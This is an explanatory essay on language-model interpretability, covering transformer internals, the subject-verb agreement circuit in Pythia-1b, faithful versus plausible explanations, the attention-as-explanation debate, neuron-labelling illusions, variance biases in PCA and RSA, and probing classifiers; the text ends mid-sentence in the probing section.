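# What explanations of deep language models reveal about their internal structure

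## Hidden states, internal structure and what counts as an explanation

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running such a model repeatedly, one fragment at a time. Nearly all of today's language models use a 2017 design called the transformer, and they are "deep" because they process text in many successive layers. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The trained model then does things for which no engineer wrote a rule, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Interpretability is the study of how models do these things. Much of this research inspects the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes between input and output. An open question for all such work is how far these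 vectors reveal the model's internal organisation.

### One sentence through a transformer

An English speaker continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1b, a small model with publicly available weights, handles such phrases.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, here five. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports that the vocabulary of the Pythia models splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds". Each token has a number. "Go" is 564 and "goes" is 4566, so the numbers don't indicate that they are forms of one verb. The program uses each number to look up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix. In Pythia-1b, each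 vector has 2,048 components. The five tokens' vectors, set side by side, form a grid H with one column per token.

H then passes through 16 layers. In a standard transformer, each layer makes two additions:

H′ = H + Attn(H)

H = H′ + MLP(H′)

The H on the left of the second line is the new grid, which the model passes to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the update in this form in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leaving out a rescaling step. Pythia models differ slightly because they apply both operations to the same H and add the results together. A column of H at a given layer is a hidden state, the vector the model has computed for one token at that depth.

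Attn stands for attention, the only operation that moves information from one token to another. Each layer of Pythia-1b has eight attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "cabinet", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including "cabinet", and divides each result by the square root of the number of components in each vector. The softmax function turns the five results into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the five values using these weights, a fourth matrix converts the average back to 2,048 components, and the model adds the result to the hidden state of "cabinet". If "keys" received a large weight, the hidden state of "cabinet" now contains information computed from "keys". Some such transfer has to happen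 because the model predicts the verb from the last token, and the plural noun is three tokens earlier.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) processes each column separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is a hidden state, the Ws and bs are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number individually. In Pythia-1b, the first matrix expands 2,048 numbers to 8,192, and the second maps these back to 2,048. Researchers call each of the 8,192 units in the middle a neuron.

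Attention and the MLP only add to the hidden state, so the hidden state after any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the hidden state of "cabinet" with one vector for each entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with another softmax. Yao and colleagues count the model as correct on a pair of phrases if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The key to the cabinet". The trained Pythia-1b gets 94.8% of such pairs right.

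### Architecture, weights and algorithm

"Structure" can mean three things in a language model. The first is the architecture, which is the published plan just described. The second is the weights, the numbers that training has put into the matrices. The third is the algorithm that the weights carry out, meaning which variables the model computes and how they depend on one another. An algorithm for subject-verb agreement might find the subject, record whether it is plural, and bring that record to the position where the model predicts the verb. The architecture permits this algorithm and many others. When researchers ask about a model's internal structure, they usually mean the algorithm.

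Anyone can download an open model's architecture and weights and print every hidden state for any input. The model's algorithm is still unknown, partly because people specify how a model learns and not what it learns, as Barez and colleagues put it. In conventional software, programmers specify the rules themselves. *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowledge of a system's high-level rules, knowledge of how code realises them, and knowledge of what happened in a particular run. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) applies Creel's account to the program Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove the four-colour theorem, where mathematicians know the rules and can see how the code follows them. People can have a language model's code and an exact record of any run without knowing its high-level rules.

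The numbers also come without labels, and no fixed dictionary could supply them. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a network with three-number hidden states that encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If every step of the network is linear, its matrices can be rewritten so that the same concepts become (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). This doesn't change the network's visible behaviour, but the individual positions no longer have a meaning. Real transformers are not linear throughout. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual positions inside an MLP some significance. The residual stream contains no such operation, so a concept may lie along any direction in it, spread over all 2,048 numbers.

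Behaviour can reveal little about changes in a model's internal structure. Yao and colleagues tracked Pythia-1b during training and found that it got 99.0% of agreement pairs right within the first 2% of the steps. At that point, two attention heads carried nearly all the information about grammatical number. Later in training, a different head, two layers earlier, took over most of this role, and fewer neurons mattered. The model's choices between "is" and "are" showed only a slight decline in accuracy and no sign of the reorganisation.

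### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model is a statement offered to answer why or how the model produced some behaviour, and it may be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set the vocabulary that researchers now use for this problem, though they trace the word "faithful" to a 1985 paper. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

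An explanation can be faithful to a model without making sense to people, or the reverse. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) gives two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody understand the model. If people were asked how they would do the task themselves, and their answer was presented as an explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing, but it would have no connection with the model.

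People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need an explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting reflects nothing in the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a third quality, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful account of how the model reached it.

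They also argue that complete faithfulness cannot be achieved in practice. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

A faithful explanation has to match the model's "process", but this leaves open what that process is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption with a strong counterexample: different sorting algorithms return identical lists by quite different steps. If they are right, agreement with a model's outputs cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because the explanation also has to get something right about the algorithm. Understanding, unlike faithfulness, is a person's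 grasp of the model, and it shows when that person correctly answers questions about cases the explanation did not mention.

### Four claims about one hidden state

Suppose someone says that the model in our example wrote "are" because the hidden state of "keys" encodes a plural. This explanation combines several claims that differ in strength. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by comparing interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers have met the same difficulties. The paper makes an argument about inference and reports no new experiment. Three of its principles separate four claims, about presence, use, role and organisation.

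A hypothetical small model reads "The dogs near the gate". In its third layer, the hidden state of every plural noun measures about 4 along a certain direction, and that of every singular noun about 0.

| Claim | What it asserts here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The hidden state of "dogs" contains the information that the noun is plural. | A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) tells plural from singular for nouns outside its training data. |
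| Use | The model relies on this information when it chooses the verb. | Changing the 4 to 0, and nothing else, turns "are" into "is"; in ordinary runs the value varies as the claim requires. |
| Role | The information does a specified job: it is a record of the noun's number, which a later step copies. | An experiment in which this job and its rivals lead to different results. |
| Organisation | The jobs fit together in a specified way: one attention head copies the record from "dogs" to "gate", and an MLP there converts it into a preference for "are". | Blocking connections singly and in combination, while measuring the quantities in between. |

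A model can use only the information it encodes, but it does not necessarily use all of it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call an encoding functional if the model uses it, and spurious if a probe can find it but the model does not use it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70m, a smaller relative of Pythia-1b, marks plural nouns in several ways, not all of which affect the verb.

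Evidence that a model uses information in its hidden states comes from interventions, which change a hidden state during a run. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a masked word. They found a small set of directions that separated singular from plural subjects and flipped the hidden states to the opposite side. Before the change, BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7% of the time. After they flipped every token's hidden state in layer 8, it chose *wrongly* 84.6% of the time. Flipping only the subject's hidden state in that layer left accuracy at 57.5%, so by then the information was in several places. To check for general damage, they applied the same intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. It did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, whereas altering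 randomly chosen directions harmed them severely. These results are strong evidence that BERT uses the encoding, at least for the one sentence template they tested.

A successful intervention can still mislead, because it shows what the network would do in a state that it may never enter by itself. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a direction in Pythia-70m that reliably pushed the model towards plural verbs when they set it to a high value at the end of phrases such as "The dogs that the woman sees". In undisturbed runs, the value along this direction followed the grammatical number of "woman", and the model did not use it to make the next verb agree with "dogs". The table therefore also covers ordinary runs.

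Knowing that the model uses the 4 does not settle what the 4 does. In the invented model, an attention head might copy the 4 to "gate". Alternatively, the 4 might make the head give "dogs" a large weight, while the head copies a different mark of the plural from the same hidden state. Changing 4 to 0 turns "are" into "is" in both cases. To distinguish them, one can repeat the change while holding the attention weights at their original values. The verb still becomes "is" if the head copies the 4, but it stays "are" if the 4 only affects the weight, because the head still copies the other mark. Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of test, in which researchers state the operation and then derive where the effect should appear and what should remain unchanged.

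They also warn against inferring a component's function from the size of an intervention's effect. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a particular brain region disrupts song immediately, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden intervention also disturbs downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore depends on both the component and the rest of the network.

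To illustrate organisation, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover in time. Neither result alone would have shown that the halves back each other up. Similarly, two heads in the invented model might each be able to bring the plural to "gate", and blocking them one at a time would then make both look dispensable.

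Yao and colleagues come close to making a claim this strong about a real model. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, they describe ten neurons at the subject that respond strongly to plural nouns, one attention head that carries the information to the last token, and eight neurons there that affect the choice of verb, some of them against the correct form. When they replaced the activity of these 19 components with its average, 78% of the model's preference for the right verb disappeared. When they substituted the activity from the phrase with the opposite number, the preference shifted 83% as far as it does when the noun itself is changed. They do not present this as the complete mechanism. They picked some of the neurons by hand, a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, and they left out the first MLP at the subject, where they suspect the model constructs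 the plural signal.

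## Patterns that can be seen directly: attention weights, neurons and distances between hidden states

Yao and colleagues needed many interventions to describe the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b. Researchers often start with simpler methods that don't require training a second network or altering the model's computation. They run the model and look at its attention weights, the texts that activate a neuron most, or the inputs that have similar hidden states. The patterns are often striking, but a clear pattern can have several causes, some of which have little to do with the model's algorithm.

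### Heatmaps of attention

In symbols, the weight that a transformer's attention head gives to token t is

α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_s exp(q·k_s / √d)

where q is the query, k_t is the key of token t, d is the number of components in each, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can see. It is easy to colour each word by its weight and read the resulting heatmap as a list of reasons. A weight of 0.7 on "keys" would suggest that the model wrote "are" because of "keys".

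The argument over this reading began with an older kind of network, the BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions and computes a hidden state h_t for each word. Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs in *Attention is not Explanation*. In their models, a single attention layer averages the hidden states into one vector, Σ α_t h_t, where α_t is the attention weight on word t, and a final layer turns that vector into a prediction. Most of their reported results use an earlier scoring formula, v·tanh(W₁h_t + W₂q), instead of the dot product, which gave similar results. They reasoned that if the weights faithfully explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

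One study compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, or how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical order and 0 for no correspondence. On film reviews, the attention ranking had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient ranking and about 0.30 with the deletion ranking. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ with the gradient was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The other two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

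The agreement improved when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. On film reviews, τ with the gradient rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers the agreement because its hidden state for "waste" may already contain information from every other word in the review. A large weight at that position would then apply to this mixture, even though the heatmap colours only the word "waste".

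One test kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights, to see whether the prediction would change. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when one word had originally received a large share. A second test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had given a large weight to "waste". Moving the emphasis to "was" left the prediction at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Such substitutes were common. The main exception was a set of hospital notes in which a few words strongly indicate diabetes. When the model had predicted diabetes, moving attention away from those words did change its answer.

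In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer and ignoring what earlier layers had done to the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision about a text's topic or review rating. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, erasing the top-weighted sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither erasure changed the decision.

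Next they erased items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and repeated this with an order based on gradients. In every model whose hidden states mixed information from several words, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their results also support Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the encoder, since decisions were far harder to change when a recurrent network had spread the relevant information over many positions.

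### The reply, and two meanings of "explanation"

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument based on substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. A network learns its attention together with its other layers, so weights inserted from outside may not be a fair alternative to the learned ones.

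Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they trained models with equal weights on every word, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does equally well without learned attention, it is unsurprising that its attention weights can be rearranged without harm, so they dropped the two news tasks. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For notes without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable.

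Then they built a fairer adversary. They trained a complete network to match the original's predictions on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible, by minimising

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original. TVD measures the distance between their predictions, KL measures how far their attention weights diverge, and λ sets the balance. It worked. On film reviews the adversary scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average divergence in attention of 0.405 on a different scale that ends at about 0.69. The weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text, but they came from a real trained model.

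Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. If the weights indicate which words matter, they should help this network too. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
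| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. It did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights on both film-review tasks. These results are good evidence that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words are relevant to the answer. They are weaker evidence about why the BiLSTM gave its answer, because another network's success with the weights does not show how the BiLSTM used them.

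By this point the two sides disagreed more about the meaning of "explanation" than about the experiments. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second set of weights does not refute the first, and researchers should test plausibility by asking people. They accepted that if an explanation has to be faithful, very different weights behind the same prediction are a problem, and said that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious. Jain and Wallace had been concerned with faithfulness from the start. They acknowledged that a text might support several good explanations, but thought a model should then highlight all of them.

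*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention-based explanations improve people's understanding of a model, and concluded that they cannot.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, applied the interventionist account of causation from the philosophy of science to the dispute. On this account, a causal claim needs a "surgical" intervention, one that changes the supposed cause and nothing else that could affect the outcome. They argue that attention layers over text do not permit such interventions and so cannot provide causal explanations, although they can still provide other kinds. The argument is persuasive about heatmaps, where the weight, the hidden state and the word are hard to separate. It seems too strong for attention in general, since experimenters can hold a transformer head's attention weights fixed while they change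 what it copies.

### Attention maps in current research

Attention heatmaps are harder to interpret in transformers because these models have many heads in many layers, and the hidden states in later layers already mix information from earlier tokens. An attention weight also doesn't reflect the length of the vector it multiplies. A token with weight 0.8 and a transformed value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a token with weight 0.2 and a transformed value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 1. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a correction that accounts for the length of the transformed value vector. It also reports a more basic objection by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why the faithfulness of attention matters when other methods already measure the importance of input words.

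In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat the dispute as part of the field's history, a response to the wave of attention visualisations that followed the transformer. They list attention-sparse training among the newer methods that try to make a model interpretable by design. Researchers now usually treat ordinary attention maps as a source of hypotheses, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) does. If a map suggests that a certain head links verbs to their subjects, researchers test this by disabling the head and checking whether subject-verb agreement gets worse.

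Sometimes attention maps don't even suggest a hypothesis. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why models use a word after an instruction not to use it. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 in both failures and successes, so inattention to the prohibition doesn't appear to explain the failures. The model attended more to the mention of the forbidden word, but by about the same amount in failures (0.011) and successes (0.012). These averages over heads and layers could conceal a difference in one head. The paper also warns that attention weights indicate how a model routes information but do not directly indicate whether the model uses it.

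### Labelling a neuron by its favourite texts

To label a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of texts, records how strongly each one activates the neuron, and reads the top ten. If all ten mention colours, the researcher may call it a colour neuron.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this with 624,712 sentences from four collections. For each sentence, they took BERT's final hidden state for a special marker at the start of the input, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. This vector has 768 components, and they called each component a neuron. (These are positions in a hidden state, not the units inside an MLP.)

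The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each text collection, so a label based on only one collection would have seemed clear but been misleading. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of particular songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. Among Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

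Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, against 14% of the random sets, so the patterns in the top-ranked sentences were mostly real. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

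The annotators also examined the sentences that scored highest along random directions, or arbitrary mixtures of all 768 components. They found patterns in 82% of these sets, about as often as for the neurons. A convincing pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that the model uses that direction as a unit. This fits the fact that individual positions in the residual stream have no guaranteed meaning.

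Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's hidden states. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, and each of the four collections occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours at one edge of a region, so they resemble one another. Similarly, the northernmost towns in France have Flemish names and people speak German in the northernmost towns in Italy, but the direction north doesn't represent either language.

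Unusual sentences and annotators who see patterns too readily also contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found only 0.56.

Some directions do have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands of rising activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. A word's frequency would rise or fall steadily through all five bands 1.7% of the time by chance, but it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection. About 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections, when chance would produce almost none. A researcher who reads only the top ten sentences can easily miss these trends, because those sentences may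 have something more noticeable in common.

They advise testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using a highly varied text collection and studying only neurons that promote a particular next token. The top texts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the collection, though the paper notes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron responds most strongly in just one kind of text. It also disabled attention heads associated with these neurons. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on texts where the head had been active, which is evidence about what the model uses that a list of top texts cannot provide.

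The BERT study mostly examines the last layer, with only an informal look at two earlier ones, and it does not establish how common the illusion is for neurons inside an MLP. There is more reason to expect those neurons to have individual meanings, because the function σ acts on each of them separately. In 2026, researchers took new interest in them as an alternative to the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

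### Large components and important components

Researchers also look at how hidden states are arranged relative to one another. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two components often shows neat clusters, but these may not reflect the information the model relies on most.

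A small invented model shows how this can go wrong. Its hidden states have two components. The first is 4 if the subject is an animal and −4 if it is a thing. The model uses this component elsewhere to choose between "who" and "which". The second is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. To choose between "is" and "are", the model multiplies the second component by 3. The result is the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

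| Phrase | Hidden state at "gate" | "Are" score minus "is" score |
|---|---|---|
| The dog near the gate | (4, −1) | −3 |
| The dogs near the gate | (4, 1) | 3 |
| The key near the gate | (−4, −1) | −3 |
| The keys near the gate | (−4, 1) | 3 |

Both components average zero, so their variances are 4² = 16 and 1² = 1. The first principal component separates animals from things and accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. If a researcher discards the other 6% as a detail, the difference in scores becomes zero for every phrase, and the model can no longer choose between "is" and "are". Discarding the 94% instead does not affect the choice of verb. Distances are misleading in the same way. "The dog" is 2 units from "the dogs" and 8 from "the key", although it takes the same verb as "the key" and a different one from "the dogs".

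Real networks can develop this imbalance in training. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each network was trained to output an easy feature, the value of one particular input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks output both perfectly on new strings. Each feature determines one answer, so both have the same role in the layer just before the output.

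To measure how much room each feature takes up, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the hidden states from the feature's value alone and computed

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the hidden states).

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The first two principal components showed two clean clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When they kept just those two components, one network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Its performance on the hard feature began to recover only when they kept at least four components.

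The researchers found two main reasons for the gap. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner end up with more variance. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, and a network can spread it over several intermediate patterns that a simple measurement misses. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features that were rarer in the training data also had smaller shares of the variance, even though the networks' outputs for them were just as accurate.

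Transformers showed similar effects. In one group of transformers that answered questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. A PCA plot of such a model could therefore easily fail to show whether a noun is singular or plural, even though this determines the choice between "is" and "are".

The imbalance does not always favour simple features. In image networks with one common design, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although the networks learned colour first. Some choices of training method also slightly favoured hard features. A feature that accounts for little of the variance therefore isn't necessarily unimportant or complex.

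Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active features, can account for a large share of the variance in those states even when the model has learned nothing about language. Solinsky and Pakhomov used them on Pythia-70m before and after training, and they accounted for about the same fraction of the variance in both cases.

### Comparing two networks by their distances

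Two networks may have hidden states of different sizes, so researchers can't compare them number by number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances instead. In the version that *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses, one computes the squared distance D_ij between every pair of inputs i and j in each network, and then the cosine similarity of the two sets of distances:

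RSA(X, Y) = Σ D^X_ij D^Y_ij / (‖D^X‖ ‖D^Y‖)

A score of 1 means that the two sets of distances are proportional.

Suppose we compare the invented model with two simpler ones. One has only the animal component, so it cannot choose a verb. The other has only the number component and chooses verbs perfectly. The invented model's RSA score is 0.999 with the first and 0.54 with the second. By this measure it is almost identical to the model that cannot choose verbs, even though it can choose them itself.

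Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in trained networks. Networks that computed two hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. Changing the distance measure made little difference.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) explains mathematically when RSA scores can be trusted, using deep networks in which every step is linear. Many sets of weights compute the same function, and the distances between hidden states can vary widely among them. As the weights change from one of these sets to another, the RSA score varies unpredictably, even between networks that behave identically. The score reliably reflects the function only if a further constraint leaves just one possible set of distances. Two different constraints can each do this and still leave different sets.

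Lampinen and colleagues give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, where inspecting the hidden values reveals almost nothing. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and every intermediate value is itself encrypted. A system can therefore compute with information that no simple analysis of its internal states would find, but this doesn't make such states likely in practice. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical constraints may push trained networks towards more readable formats.

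### Can researchers correct for the imbalance?

One reply is that variance differences are real facts about a network and shouldn't count as biases. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a smaller push flipped the network's answer about the hard feature, so a feature's share of variance may be related to how robust it is. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, but they object to the conclusions researchers draw when they treat variance as a measure of importance.

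A more practical response is to measure the imbalance and correct for it. In the invented model, dividing each component by its standard deviation gives both the same variance, and the RSA scores with the two simpler models both become 0.87. Researchers can also measure how well each network's hidden states predict the other's. The animal-only model predicts 94% of the variance in the full model overall, but checking the components separately shows that it predicts 100% of the variance for animals and 0% for number.

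*Contravariance Theory* (2026), a paper on comparing networks with brains, points out that rescaling a network's components changes its RSA score even though each version still predicts the other perfectly. According to the paper, predicting in both directions should reveal components that one system lacks. It also discusses corrections for noise and for uneven sampling of neurons, but notes that recordings from one small area can remain biased however many neurons they include. This bias is less serious for open language models, where researchers can record every unit.

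Equal scaling can amplify irrelevant variation. Suppose the invented model also had a third component that varied randomly between 0.1 and −0.1 and affected nothing. After rescaling, this noise would count as much as grammatical number. Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection about their own small networks, where all but two dimensions of the final hidden state are irrelevant to the answers.

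A better correction would weight each direction by its effect on the output. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) describes a measure of how far the predicted probabilities move when a hidden state h shifts slightly in direction v. For a choice between two words, if the difference in scores is w·h and p is the probability of one word, this sensitivity is p(1 − p)(w·v)². In the invented model it is 0 along the animal component and about 0.41 along the number component, which reverses the ranking by variance. The measure covers only small changes around one hidden state and the step from that state to the next word, so it would not count the animal component's role in helping the model choose between "who" and "which" later in the sentence.

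Interventions can confirm that a low-variance feature matters. Lampinen and colleagues shifted hidden states along the direction for the hard feature. They could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing any answer about the easy one, although very large shifts affected both. But they knew which features to look for because they had designed the task. They point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as PCA, and so may confirm one real mechanism but miss others. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the features already found account for all of it, which is feasible for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model. Researchers can instead train a probe to look for a property they can name in advance, such as grammatical number, even if it accounts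 for little of the variance.

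## Training a classifier to read a hidden state

Barez and colleagues describe how researchers, mostly between 2016 and 2019, trained small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to build a long catalogue of what those states contain. Even when a probe is accurate, it may be computing much of the answer itself, and the model may never use the information the probe finds.

### From labelled sentences to a trained probe

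To build a probe for grammatical number, researchers run a model on a few thousand sentences and save the hidden state of every noun at one layer. They label each hidden state "singular" or "plural", using human annotations or an automatic parser. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Then they fit

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, training adjusts W and b, and g is usually the softmax function. This is a linear probe, because it computes only weighted sums of the numbers in h before applying g. With two labels, it reduces to one list of weights w, and the probability of "plural" is 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

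In the invented model from the previous section, the hidden state for "The dogs near the gate" was (4, 1), and only the second number depended on whether the noun was plural. A probe with w = (0, 3) and b = 0 gives "plural" a probability of 0.95 for this phrase and 0.05 for "The dog near the gate". The probe ignores the first number, which varies much more.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on hidden states that were not used to train it. Both the sentences and the nouns should be new, because otherwise the probe could memorise that "dogs" is plural. Researchers often train a separate probe at each layer and compare the scores to find out where the information becomes available.

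A probe can also look for relations between words. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe of 2019 tries to recover the syntax tree of a whole sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", the words "cabinet" and "vanished" are neighbours, but a common style of tree puts three links between them: "cabinet" depends on "to", "to" depends on "keys", and "keys" depends on "vanished". "Keys" and "vanished" are four words apart but only one link apart. The probe learns a single matrix B and computes, for words i and j,

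d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training on many sentences with known trees adjusts B until this squared distance is close to the number of links between the two words in the tree. If B also works on new sentences, the hidden states contain an arrangement of the words that resembles the tree.

Hewitt and Manning found that these distances correlated highly with real syntax trees. However, *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments with specially designed sentences, syntax was difficult to separate from other signals, such as the words' meanings or how close together they stood. Neighbouring words are often linked in the tree, so a probe can get many distances roughly right from word order alone.

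### Memorisation and control tasks

It is usually easy to tell from a hidden state which word it belongs to, so a probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise a label for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a probe can memorise.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dogs" happens to draw "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. The language model cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

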